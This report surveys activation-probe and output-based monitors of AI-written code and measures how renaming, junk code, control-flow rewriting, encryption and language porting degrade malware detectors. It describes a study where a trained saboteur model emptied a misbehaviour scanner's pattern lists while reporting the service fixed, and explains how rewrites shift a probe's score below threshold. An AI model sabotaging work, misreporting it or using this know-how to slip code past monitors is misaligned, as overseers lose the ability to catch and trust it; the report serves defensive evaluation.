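# Activation-based monitors of AI-written code and deliberate obfuscation

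## How code monitors work and what obfuscation does to code

An activation-based monitor is a program that judges code by the numbers a language model computes internally while it reads or writes that code. An output-based check looks only at the finished code or at what the code does when it runs. Both kinds of monitor matter more as AI systems take over programming. Wiryadi (2026) notes in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* that coding agents write a growing share of production code and that human security review cannot keep pace. People who want harmful code to pass inspection have long disguised it, for instance by renaming its parts or encrypting it until it runs. It is an open question which kind of monitor these disguises weaken less.

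### Malicious, sabotaged and vulnerable code

Malicious code is meant to do harm. The US government's definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, covers software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An example is a program that copies saved passwords to a stranger's server.

Sabotaged code is useful code in which the author has planted a flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work. They asked one of these models to repair a crashing service that scans AI outputs for signs of misbehaviour. The model reported the problem fixed, but it had emptied the lists of patterns that the service searched for, so the service could no longer detect anything.

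Vulnerable code contains an unintentional weakness that an attacker could exploit. *Code2Image* (2021) distinguishes a vulnerability from a bug, which is a defect that an attacker may or may not be able to exploit.

Vulnerabilities and sabotage are easy to confuse because the text of a program often doesn't show which one a flaw is. A missing check on user input is a vulnerability if the programmer forgot it and sabotage if the programmer left it out on purpose, and the code can be identical in both cases. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) calls a planted flaw that looks like an accident a "bugdoor" and describes intent as especially hard to establish. Treutlein and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured sabotage. They asked a grading model to find any flaw that could indicate sabotage, and it found some in the work of benign models too. The grader never flagged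 the benign models when it was asked only for clear signals, such as destruction that no mistake could explain.

The labels on a monitor's training examples are therefore a better guide to what it detects than its name. A detector trained on flawed functions and their repaired versions detects flaws, and researchers would have to test whether it also responds to intent. Some targets are also rarer than others. In GitHub's random sample of 521 security advisories, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, compared with 0.2% of the vulnerability alerts that GitHub sent to developers.

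### Who disguises code

The simplest case is a user with bad intentions. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own machines, which ran coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Some malware calls a language model on its own. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's source code and then saved the obfuscated version. Cybersecurity Dive reported that parts of the program were still inactive, and Google called the technique nascent. Half a year later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as industrial in scale, though that description covers all uses, not obfuscation specifically.

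A flaw can also come from someone who poisons the training data by adding examples that teach a model to write the flaw whenever a certain cue appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The person who later asks the model for code may be innocent. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of backdoors in code models, cites earlier poisoning attacks on code completion and code search. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch.

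Finally, the model itself may sabotage the code it writes. In 2024 Anthropic was already testing whether its models could insert subtle bugs into codebases over time without detection. The saboteurs in the 2026 experiment were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. An audit that catches them is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a model that conceals its work.

The information available to a monitor differs between these cases. If the model that produces the code (the writing model) composes the disguised version itself, the monitor can examine that model's activations as it processes the request, writes out any reasoning, and generates the code. If the code arrives from elsewhere already disguised, there is no writing model to examine, and the monitor has only the finished text.

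### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers for each token at every layer.

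A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, who used it as a diagnostic: they wanted to know what information a simple linear readout could recover from a model's internal states, and at which layer. Safety researchers later turned the diagnostic into an alarm. The standard form is

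$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe without changing the language model. They collect labeled examples, record the model's activations on each, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the bad examples score high and the harmless ones score low.

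The formula takes a single $h$, but a file of code has many tokens, so the monitor has to pool them. McKenzie and colleagues compared several pooling methods, including the average over all tokens, the last token, and the single highest-scoring token. Each has an obvious weakness for code. An average dilutes one bad line in a long file, and one odd token can determine the maximum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites the maximum's sensitivity to single tokens as a reason to average scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens.

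An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows what a disguise could do. Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, and suppose that a malicious function gives $h = (1.5, 0.5)$. Then

$$w \cdot h + b = 2(1.5) - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5,$$

and the score is 0.82. Someone now rewrites the function without changing its behaviour, and the rewrite moves $h$ to $(0.8, 1.0)$. The sum falls to $1.6 - 1.0 - 1 = -0.4$ and the score to 0.40. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the original and passes the rewrite.

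But a different rewrite might have moved $h$ to $(2.0, 1.5)$. That is also a large move, yet the sum is still $4.0 - 1.5 - 1 = 1.5$, so the score stays at 0.82. A linear probe fails when the activations shift against $w$, but shifts perpendicular to $w$ leave its score unchanged. Every rewrite of the text changes some activations, and the direction of the change can't be predicted from the formula, so researchers have to measure it to find out whether the probe still works.

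A probe becomes a monitor once someone sets a threshold that triggers an alert. Some activation-based monitors are not linear throughout. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) put a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, before the same weighted sum and sigmoid.

### Writing model, reviewing model, finished code

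A probe on the model writing the code works as the model writes. It needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has to compute anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run a second language model as the monitor. But Wiryadi points out that the most widely used coding agents are closed, so the teams that deploy them cannot obtain their activations.

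Such a team can instead give the finished code to a second model with open weights and attach the probe to that reviewing model. This works for code from any source, including code written by humans. However, the reviewing model doesn't have the request or the reasoning behind the code unless someone supplies them.

An output-based check uses no activations. It may be a search for known patterns, a classifier trained on code, a test run, or a language model asked for a verdict. The last is easy to confuse with a probe on a reviewing model, since the same model may process the same file in both cases, but a probe takes its answer from the model's activations rather than its written reply.

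Neither activation-based monitors nor language models that read the text are consistently better at detecting harm. At a threshold where 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text-reading model caught 55%. Alfano and colleagues found the reverse for cyber misuse. Their monitor caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of agent activity and a text-reading model caught 72.7%, with a limit of 5% on flagged benign records in validation. They trained their monitor on over a million labelled stretches of agent activity, whereas McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and tested on quite different data, which may explain much of the gap. Because both results concern conversations and agent activity, they don't show which approach works better on deliberately obfuscated code.

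### What obfuscation changes

Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide what it does without changing its behaviour. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) gives the classic definition, which requires the new program to have the same observable behaviour as the original. If the original finishes normally, the new version must also finish and produce the same output, but it may run slower or use more memory.

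Here is a harmless function that computes an average price:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

And here it is after renaming:

```python
def f1(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        b = b + c
    return b / len(a)
```

Given the list 2, 4, 6, both return 4. Changing the names doesn't affect what the computer does, but it removes most of the meaning for a human reader. It also gives a language model different tokens, so the model computes different activations.

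Collberg and colleagues classify renaming as a layout change. Deeper transformations alter how a program stores its data or the order in which its steps run. They wanted to stop competitors from extracting trade secrets from Java programs, which are easy to turn back into readable source. Plenty of obfuscated code therefore has a legitimate purpose, so a monitor that treats obfuscation as proof of malice will accuse honest companies.

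They also proposed ways to grade a transformation, including its potency, which is how much it confuses a human reader. If $E$ is some measure of a program's complexity, the potency of a change from $P$ to $P'$ is $E(P')/E(P) - 1$. If $E$ is program length, counted in operators and operands, the renaming above has a potency of zero, although any reader would say that the second version is harder to follow. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) examines difficulties with such definitions but still takes the 1997 criteria as its starting point. Potency concerns human readers and is a separate quantity from how far a transformation moves a probe's score.

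Security tools have traditionally analyzed disguised programs in two ways. Static analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest kind looks for a signature, a pattern specific to one known piece of malware. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) explains that obfuscation lets a single variant circulate as many files that have different digital fingerprints but substantially the same function. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs, mainly hinders static analysis. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment and records what it does. It doesn't depend on how the code looks, but, as *Code2Image* points out, it covers only the paths the program takes during the test. *Information Security Based on LLM Approaches* (2025) adds that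 malicious code may interfere with the environment that observes it.

Under this division, a probe on a reviewing model is a static method because the model processes the program's text and nobody runs the program. So there is no reason to assume that using activations lets the probe avoid the problems of static analysis.

### Shortcut features and distribution shift

A classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut feature, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what makes an item harmful. Raff and Nicholas describe malware detectors whose harmless training examples all came from a fresh installation of Windows. The detectors learned to look for the string "Microsoft Windows" and treated everything without it as malware.

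Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, measured how much such a cue can inflate a detector's results. They trained classifiers on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. Then they repeated the experiment with both kinds of app taken from Google's store, so that an app's origin no longer revealed whether it was malicious. Recall, the share of malicious apps that a detector flags, fell from 96% to 85% for one classifier and from 88% to 73% for another. Before the change, a web address belonging to Google's store was among the first classifier's five strongest signs of a harmless app.

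Probes are classifiers too, so they can also learn features that merely correlate with malicious code in the training set. If the malicious examples have revealing function names and the harmless ones don't, a probe may rely on the names, and renaming the functions will then make it fail. The opposite error is harder to notice. If most of the malicious examples are obfuscated and the harmless ones aren't, the probe may learn to detect obfuscation instead, and it will look robust in any test where only the malicious code is obfuscated.

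Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Shift can happen unintentionally, as compilers and software libraries change, or deliberately, through obfuscation. Raff and Nicholas note that malware shifts faster than other software because its authors modify it to avoid detection.

### What it means for a monitor to survive a disguise

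The rest of this report measures whether a monitor survives obfuscation by comparing its recall on disguised code with its recall on the same code undisguised, at the same false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Both measurements must use the same programs, since a drop in recall might otherwise only mean that the second batch was harder. The false positive rate has to stay fixed because lowering the monitor's threshold can restore lost recall while causing more false alarms. The harmless sample should also include obfuscated programs, or a monitor that flags everything obfuscated will pass the test.

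Many papers instead report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it summarises performance over all thresholds, including impractical ones. The type of probe that McKenzie and colleagues selected averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data. The 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate comes from the same study.

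A low false positive rate matters because bad code is rare. Consider a hypothetical company that makes 1,000,000 code changes, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor has a 1% false positive rate, and its recall is 60% on plain code and 30% on obfuscated code.

| | Bad code undisguised | Bad code disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Bad changes missed | 40 | 70 |
| Harmless changes flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
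| Alarms per bad change found | about 168 | about 334 |

The reviewers' workload hardly changes, but they find half as much. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this drop because it is about 99% in both columns. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have even higher accuracy, at 99.99%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. It assumed a million log records a day, twenty of them from real intrusions. Even with perfect recall, at most about one record in 100,000 could raise a false alarm if two thirds of the alarms were to be genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than recall does. The 1% false alarm rate in the table is realistic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive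 Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning intrusion detectors at that time still had rates of around one in a hundred.

False positive rates also transfer poorly between datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests and found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A monitor's recall on disguised code is therefore hard to interpret unless the same experiment also measured its false positive rate on harmless code similar to what it will check in use.

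## Renaming and rearranging code

Renamed or rearranged code is still ordinary code in its original language, so a static detector can process all of it. Whether the detector still works depends on whether the disguise alters the features it uses. Most of the measurements concern malware detectors for Android apps and JavaScript. A smaller body of work tests language models asked to judge the code.

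### What each change touches

Renaming can replace the names a programmer chose, but not those that belong to the programming language or the operating system. The renamed version of `average` in the previous section still calls `len`, because `len` is part of Python. Similarly, an Android app that sends text messages has to call the system's function for sending them, whatever the app's own functions are called.

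Junk code is code that has no effect on the result:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    spare = 7 * 3
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

Nothing uses `spare`, so the function returns the same average as before. All the original names and calls are still there, but the sequence of instructions is different.

Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. A rewrite can reverse a condition and swap its two branches, or route a call through an extra function. For example, if function A calls B directly, a rewrite can make A call a new function C, which then calls B. The program still calls every function it did before, plus C, but its call graph, a map of which functions call which, no longer has a direct link from A to B.

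| Feature | After renaming | After adding junk code | After rearranging control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the programmer chose | Replaced | Kept, perhaps with additions | Kept |
| Text strings | Kept | Kept, perhaps with additions | Kept |
| List of system functions called | Kept | Kept, perhaps with additions | Kept |
| Order of instructions | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| Call graph | Same shape, new labels | May gain parts | Changed if calls take a new route |

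Researchers often test two other changes alongside these. Encrypting strings or other resources hides text, such as web addresses, until the program runs. Reflection looks up a function by name at run time instead of calling it directly, so static analysis may miss the call. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a Google system that undoes obfuscation in JavaScript, lists renaming, redundant instructions, altered control flow and encrypted strings among the common techniques.

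### Android detectors

An Android app has a manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. It also has compiled code, which contains instructions, strings and API calls (requests for services such as the camera or the network). Detectors differ in which of these they use.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, rebuilt 12 published detectors in one framework and trained them on the same 16,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. They then ran an obfuscation tool on separate test apps in four different ways and kept the 1,303 apps for which all four worked. Their measure was the F-score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine:

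$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. These are the results for eight of the twelve:

| Detector | Main features | Undisguised | Renamed | Resources encrypted | Code modified | Calls by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xmal | Permissions, API calls | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| RAMDA | Permissions, API calls, messages between components | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
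| Drebin | Manifest entries, API calls, strings | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| HinDroid | API calls and which of them occur together | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| MalScan | Position of sensitive API calls in the call graph | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| MSDroid | Parts of the call graph around sensitive API calls | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| MamaDroid | Which kinds of API call follow which | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |
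| DeepRefiner | Manifest entries, raw code | 0.692 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.297 | 0.612 |

The scores of Xmal and RAMDA are identical in every column. Each detector checks whether an app contains API calls from a list that its designers picked by hand. Liu and colleagues found that most calls on the lists belong to the Android system, and the obfuscation tool hardly altered those. The detectors therefore received practically the same input for the original and disguised programs, and didn't have to recognise the two as equivalent.

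Detectors that depend on the arrangement of the code did worse on average, but not in every case. MSDroid and MalScan both use the call graph, yet modifying the code halved MSDroid's score and left MalScan's about the same. MalScan measures how central certain system calls are in the whole graph, which local changes to the code may not affect much.

A constant score isn't necessarily good. RAMDA's is lower than all of Drebin's, including those on disguised apps. HinDroid's scores vary slightly but are higher than Xmal's in all five columns.

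The F-score combines two errors, missing malware and flagging harmless apps, into one number. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, reported them separately for eight detectors. They trained the detectors on equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps from 2012 to 2015. To test obfuscation, they drew a tenth of the apps from those years and applied renaming, changes in code structure, and encryption.

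Drebin's recall was 95% on both ordinary and renamed apps. Another detector, DroidDet, was as stable under renaming, but its recall fell from 94% to 56% when the researchers changed the structure of the code. Its false positive rate also fell, from 9% to 2%, which means restructuring lowered the scores of both malicious and benign apps. A lower alarm threshold might therefore have recovered some of the lost recall.

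No such adjustment would have fixed a detector called BasicBlocks, which uses blocks of instructions that always run in sequence. Restructuring breaks up these blocks. On restructured apps, the detector flagged 21% of the malicious ones and 63% of the harmless ones, so a flagged app was more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

Renaming alone greatly reduced some detectors' recall. ICCDetector, which uses the communication between an app's components, fell from 80% recall to 25%, perhaps because developers choose the names of many components. MamaDroid fell from 93% to 73%. Its performance dropped much more under renaming in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the size of the drop seems to depend on the training data and implementation details.

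These comparisons fall short of the standard in the previous section because the ordinary and disguised apps were not the same apps. Molina-Coronado and colleagues also drew the apps for the obfuscation test from the collection that had supplied the training data, and they don't mention excluding training apps. A detector may therefore have trained on the undisguised version of an app in the test. Such a leak might explain why Drebin's false positive rate was lower on renamed apps (1%) than on ordinary ones (4%). It is less likely to explain the large losses, since it should have made the detectors look better.

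*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) predicted that simple obfuscation would barely affect Drebin, because it takes most of its information from system calls. It also predicted that string encryption would remove the web addresses among Drebin's features and leave most of the others intact. The first prediction held up well, but encryption did more damage than the second suggests. In the 2022 study, encryption reduced Drebin's recall to 74% and raised its false positive rate to 14%. However, that study also encrypted other files in the app and inserted code to decrypt them, so the comparison isn't exact.

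In *Light up that Droid!*, Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025) found that obfuscation affects every type of static feature to some degree, depending on the tool, but that some features remain valid for detection. Based on this finding, they built a detector that they report is robust to obfuscation and outperforms earlier ones.

### How common disguise is in harmless apps

A monitor could treat disguised code as a warning sign if mostly criminals disguised their code. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) looked for four kinds of obfuscation in 114,560 apps from 2016 and 2017, drawn from Google's store, six Chinese app markets and two malware collections. To find apps with renamed code, the researchers trained a classifier on three-character sequences, since meaningless names contain unusual combinations. In a test, it missed 6 of 1,000 renamed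 apps and raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary ones.

Dong and colleagues found renaming in 63.5% of the malware, slightly less than in the apps from the Chinese markets, where many harmless developers rename their code because piracy is common. For the malware, they suggest that many novice writers don't know how to disguise their work. They add that some of the "malware" may be harmless apps that antivirus programs flagged because of an advertising library.

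Bayes' rule shows how little a monitor can conclude from renaming in such a market:

$$\text{odds of malice after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{renamed} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{renamed} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

When harmless apps use renaming slightly more often than malware does, the fraction is slightly below 1, and finding meaningless names in an app makes it a little less likely that the app is malware. Reflection was also about equally common in malware and harmless apps.

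String encryption, by contrast, was real evidence of malice in 2017, because almost no harmless apps used it and a larger share of the malware did. Harmless apps rarely used it partly because the obfuscator that came with Google's standard development software could rename identifiers but couldn't encrypt strings, and the tools that could were expensive or hard to configure. If a popular free tool had added string encryption, more harmless apps would have used it, and a monitor that treated it as a sign of malice would have raised more false alarms. A monitor therefore can't treat these frequencies as constant, and the ones from 2017 are too old to use for apps today.

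### JavaScript detectors and learned shortcuts

Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*, tested malware detectors on harmless and malicious code disguised in the same way. They trained four detectors on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious scripts as collected, then tested the detectors on 5,000 other scripts and on the same 5,000 after each of six transformations. The transformations included adding junk code, rearranging control flow, replacing names and strings, and minification, which shortens a script so that web pages load faster.

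They also tried three language models trained on code, including CodeBERT. They fed the scripts to each model and trained a separate classifier on the list of numbers the model computed for each script. The table gives averages over the six transformations.

| Detector | Malicious scripts missed, original | Malicious scripts missed, disguised | Harmless scripts flagged, original | Harmless scripts flagged, disguised |
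|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 0.3% | 1.9% | 13.5% | 80.4% |
| JAST | 0.2% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| ZOZZLE | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| JSTAP | 0.5% | 22.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT with classifier | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 77.5% |

When scripts are obfuscated, CUJO and CodeBERT still catch about 98% of the malware, but they also flag roughly four out of five harmless scripts. Testing them only on malicious scripts would therefore make them seem to handle obfuscation well. JSTAP raises few false alarms but misses many malicious scripts.

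The CodeBERT result is the most relevant to activation-based monitors, because its setup is close to a probe on a reviewing model. The main differences are that CodeBERT is an old, small language model and that the classifier is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), while a probe is usually linear. The other two code models did about as badly, flagging 69% and 76% of the disguised harmless scripts. A classifier can therefore learn the wrong thing even when it reads a language model's internal numbers.

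The training data probably explain a good deal of this. Ren and colleagues could not tell which of their scripts were already obfuscated, but they note that most samples were obfuscated in an earlier malware dataset that drew on the same collections. If their malicious scripts were often obfuscated and their harmless ones seldom were, obfuscation could serve as a shortcut for telling the two apart, even in the supposedly unobfuscated training set.

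They tested this mechanism by creating the bias on purpose. When they disguised only the malicious training scripts, JSTAP caught every disguised malicious script in the test, but it also flagged 81% of the disguised harmless scripts and caught only 14% of the undisguised malicious ones. When they disguised only the harmless training scripts, JSTAP caught all the undisguised malicious scripts but only 14% of the disguised ones. The other three detectors had the same tendency, though it was weaker in CUJO and ZOZZLE.

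The researchers then represented each script as a list of numbers giving its position in JSTAP's feature space, averaged the lists within each group, and measured the distances between the averages. Disguising the scripts moved them further than the distance between disguised malicious scripts and disguised harmless ones. In terms of the previous section's two-number example, the shift in $h$ was large compared with the difference the classifier had to detect.

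One remedy is to add disguised malicious and harmless scripts to the training data. This worked when the test scripts were disguised in the same way as the training scripts, with JSTAP missing 0.5% of the malware and flagging 1% of the harmless scripts. When the test scripts were disguised differently, the error rates of all four detectors were about the same as without the remedy. The detectors had apparently learned how malicious and harmless scripts differ after one type of transformation.

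Commercial antivirus programs had similar trouble. Ren and colleagues submitted about 1,460 malicious scripts to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and examined the results from eight of the more accurate ones. On average, these missed 0.8% of the original scripts and between 34% and 51% of the disguised versions, depending on the transformation. They rarely flagged harmless scripts, but one transformation raised the false positive rate above 13% for four of the programs. The programs date from 2023 or earlier and the scripts from around 2015 to 2017, and vendors may have changed their products since.

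### Language models asked for a verdict

A language model that reads code and writes a verdict has no fixed list of features that researchers could check to see whether renaming would affect it, so they have to test it. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. They asked whether a program contained a given type of vulnerability, not whether someone had planted it.

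The study used 48 short programs, half of them vulnerable and half repaired, to create 150 altered versions. Some changes were trivial, such as random names, extra blank space or a function that nothing calls. Others were meant to mislead, such as names that suggest a safe function is dangerous, or a risky library function that the program uses correctly. In the best-known result, changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4. Those percentages include the misleading changes, so they overstate the effect of trivial edits alone.

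For trivial changes, Ullah and colleagues counted how many correct answers a model lost on 12 programs. One version of PaLM2 lost one or two under each of the seven changes when the prompt contained worked examples, and none with the simplest prompt. Meta's Code Llama also lost none with the simplest prompt, but that doesn't mean it understood the code, since a model that gives every program the same verdict won't change its answer when a variable is renamed. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times on two vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, Code Llama called all four vulnerable every time.

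The count may also be too high, because some answers that changed after a rewrite might have changed without it. Although the researchers set the models to their least random setting, GPT-4 still contradicted itself on identical code. When they asked it about one vulnerable program ten times with each of three prompts, it was right eight times with one prompt, four times with another and twice with the third. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, a test has to run the model repeatedly on the original code as well and subtract the rate at which its answers change anyway.

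The misleading names exposed a more specific weakness, which Ullah and colleagues describe as a bias towards security-related names that made models overlook actual vulnerabilities. Trained detectors rely on similar shortcuts, but nobody had trained these models as detectors. A name is a reasonable clue in honest code, where programmers usually describe what a function does, but it loses its value when someone chooses it to deceive.

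GPT-4 and PaLM2 were leading models in 2023, but language models have since become far better at programming, so the figures of 17% and 26% can't be used to estimate how often renaming would mislead a model that reviews code in late 2026. A new test could reuse the design but run the model several times on each original program and count results for repaired programs separately. The separate count would keep a model that calls every program vulnerable from being rated as robust.

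## Translated code and unusual programming languages

Besides renaming and rearranging code, someone can rewrite a program in another language or compile the same source code with a different compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The new file does what the old one did but may share almost none of its contents, and antivirus programs flag such files much less often. Researchers haven't settled why, and the cause determines whether this gap in detection will close as defenders see more of these files.

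### Why the same behaviour looks different

A compiler usually adds a runtime library to the author's code to do routine jobs such as managing memory and handling errors. In C this library is small, but some languages include an entire engine for running code in every program. Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, built small programs with the same behaviour in 39 languages and counted the functions in each file. The counts ranged from 6 to 81,793. In the largest file only about 1,700 functions ran, and nearly all of those came with the language. Cisco Talos notes that analysts often struggle to tell a malware author's code from standard library code in languages outside the C family.

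Compilers also arrange data differently. Suppose a program prints the word "cat". One compiler stores the letters as the bytes `63 61 74`. Another uses two bytes per letter and stores `63 00 61 00 74 00`. A third produces instructions that put the letters into memory one by one, instead of storing the word. All three programs print "cat", but a search for `63 61 74` finds only the first.

The choice of language also changes the route through a program. A direct call specifies which function runs next, while an indirect call looks up the destination as the program runs, so a static tool may not be able to follow it. Two of the C programs that Apostolopoulos and colleagues traced made no indirect calls or jumps, while another program made more than 400,000 in a single run. In a C version, five instructions separated the request for memory from the copying of data into it, compared with more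 than 100,000 in a version written in a functional language that postpones each computation until something needs the result.

A monitor of AI-written code often reads the source before a compiler adds thousands of library functions, so it doesn't have to search through them. But translating the code into another programming language still replaces most of the tokens. A probe on a reviewing model can keep its score only if the translated code gives a similar value of $w \cdot h$. Language models share some representations across programming languages, though at least one code probe did little better than guessing on C and C++.

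### Malware families that changed language

Established groups have moved their malware from one programming language to another several times. The hacking group APT28 wrote its Zebrocy malware in Delphi and Go, and in 2019 rewrote one component in Nim. Some ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, has also changed languages. Akira moved from C++ to Rust, BlackByte from C# to Go, and Hive from Go to Rust. Apostolopoulos and colleagues observe that attackers tend to keep their methods and change only the language. Some attackers leave the old malware unchanged and put it inside a small new program written in a less common language.

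Malware authors may also choose a language for reasons other than disguise. A programmer can compile one Go program for all the major operating systems, which suits malware that attacks many kinds of device. Rust prevents certain memory errors, which may matter to a ransomware author because a leaked encryption key would let victims recover their files without paying. So a malware family's move to Rust is weak evidence that its authors were trying to avoid detection. Porting has also become easier, since language models can translate code into languages that the author doesn't know.

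### The 39-language experiment

When developers rewrite a real malware family in another language, the malware changes in many other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the language. Apostolopoulos and colleagues therefore wrote the same two payloads, the parts of malware that do the harm, in every language. One payload runs a system command that opens a remote connection. The other copies a short piece of machine code into memory and runs it. The researchers chose these simple, well-known payloads because antivirus programs normally flag them at once.

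The researchers used 50 compilers or packagers (tools that bundle a script with everything it needs to run) to produce 100 files. They added no obfuscation and submitted the files to VirusTotal, where about 70 antivirus programs scanned each one.

| | System command | Machine code in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50 | 50 |
| Overall detection | 6% | 21.7% |
| Files that no antivirus program flagged | At least 13 | 2 |
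| Files that fewer than five flagged | About 32 | About 13 |
| Antivirus programs that flagged the C versions | 4 to 22 | 21 to 51 |

The overall percentages are shares of individual verdicts, so a rate of 6% means that four or five of the 70 antivirus programs flagged the average file. It doesn't measure the share of malicious files that would get past a defender. Many organisations use a single antivirus program, so their results would depend on which one.

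The last row covers five C compilers that processed equivalent source code, so the wide range must come from the compilers. No language had a fixed level of difficulty, either. The file that triggered the most alarms with the system command was in a language whose machine-code version triggered only two.

To find out why detection varied, the researchers searched each file for the bytes of the machine-code payload. In 20 of the 50 files, the bytes were in their original order without gaps, and an average of 22 antivirus programs flagged those files. In 17 files the bytes were scattered, and the average was 13. In the remaining 13, the researchers couldn't confidently locate the payload, and the average was below 6. These results are consistent with many antivirus programs looking for a fixed run of bytes. That can't be the whole cause, because one of the files with an intact payload was flagged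 by only one program.

They also ran capa, an open-source tool that looks for what a program can do, such as running code it has just written into memory. Capa tended to fail on the same machine-code files that the antivirus programs missed. Because its rules describe capabilities rather than particular pieces of malware, the overlap suggests that the compilers had hidden more than known byte sequences.

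The detection figures may be too high. Some alarms had vague labels such as "Unsafe", one had a label for Python malware although the file contained no Python, and another had a label known to appear on harmless files. An antivirus program that reacts to an unfamiliar compiler will flag the malicious file for the wrong reason. Harmless programs from the same 50 compilers would have exposed this, but the experiment included none, so it measured recall without a matching false positive rate.

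The experiment also tested only static scanning, with two payloads. Antivirus software installed on a computer can watch what a program does after it starts, and might stop files that passed the static scans. Some of the files were still undetected after more than a year on VirusTotal, even when the researchers had them scanned again, but vendors had little reason to write signatures for test files that nobody was using in attacks.

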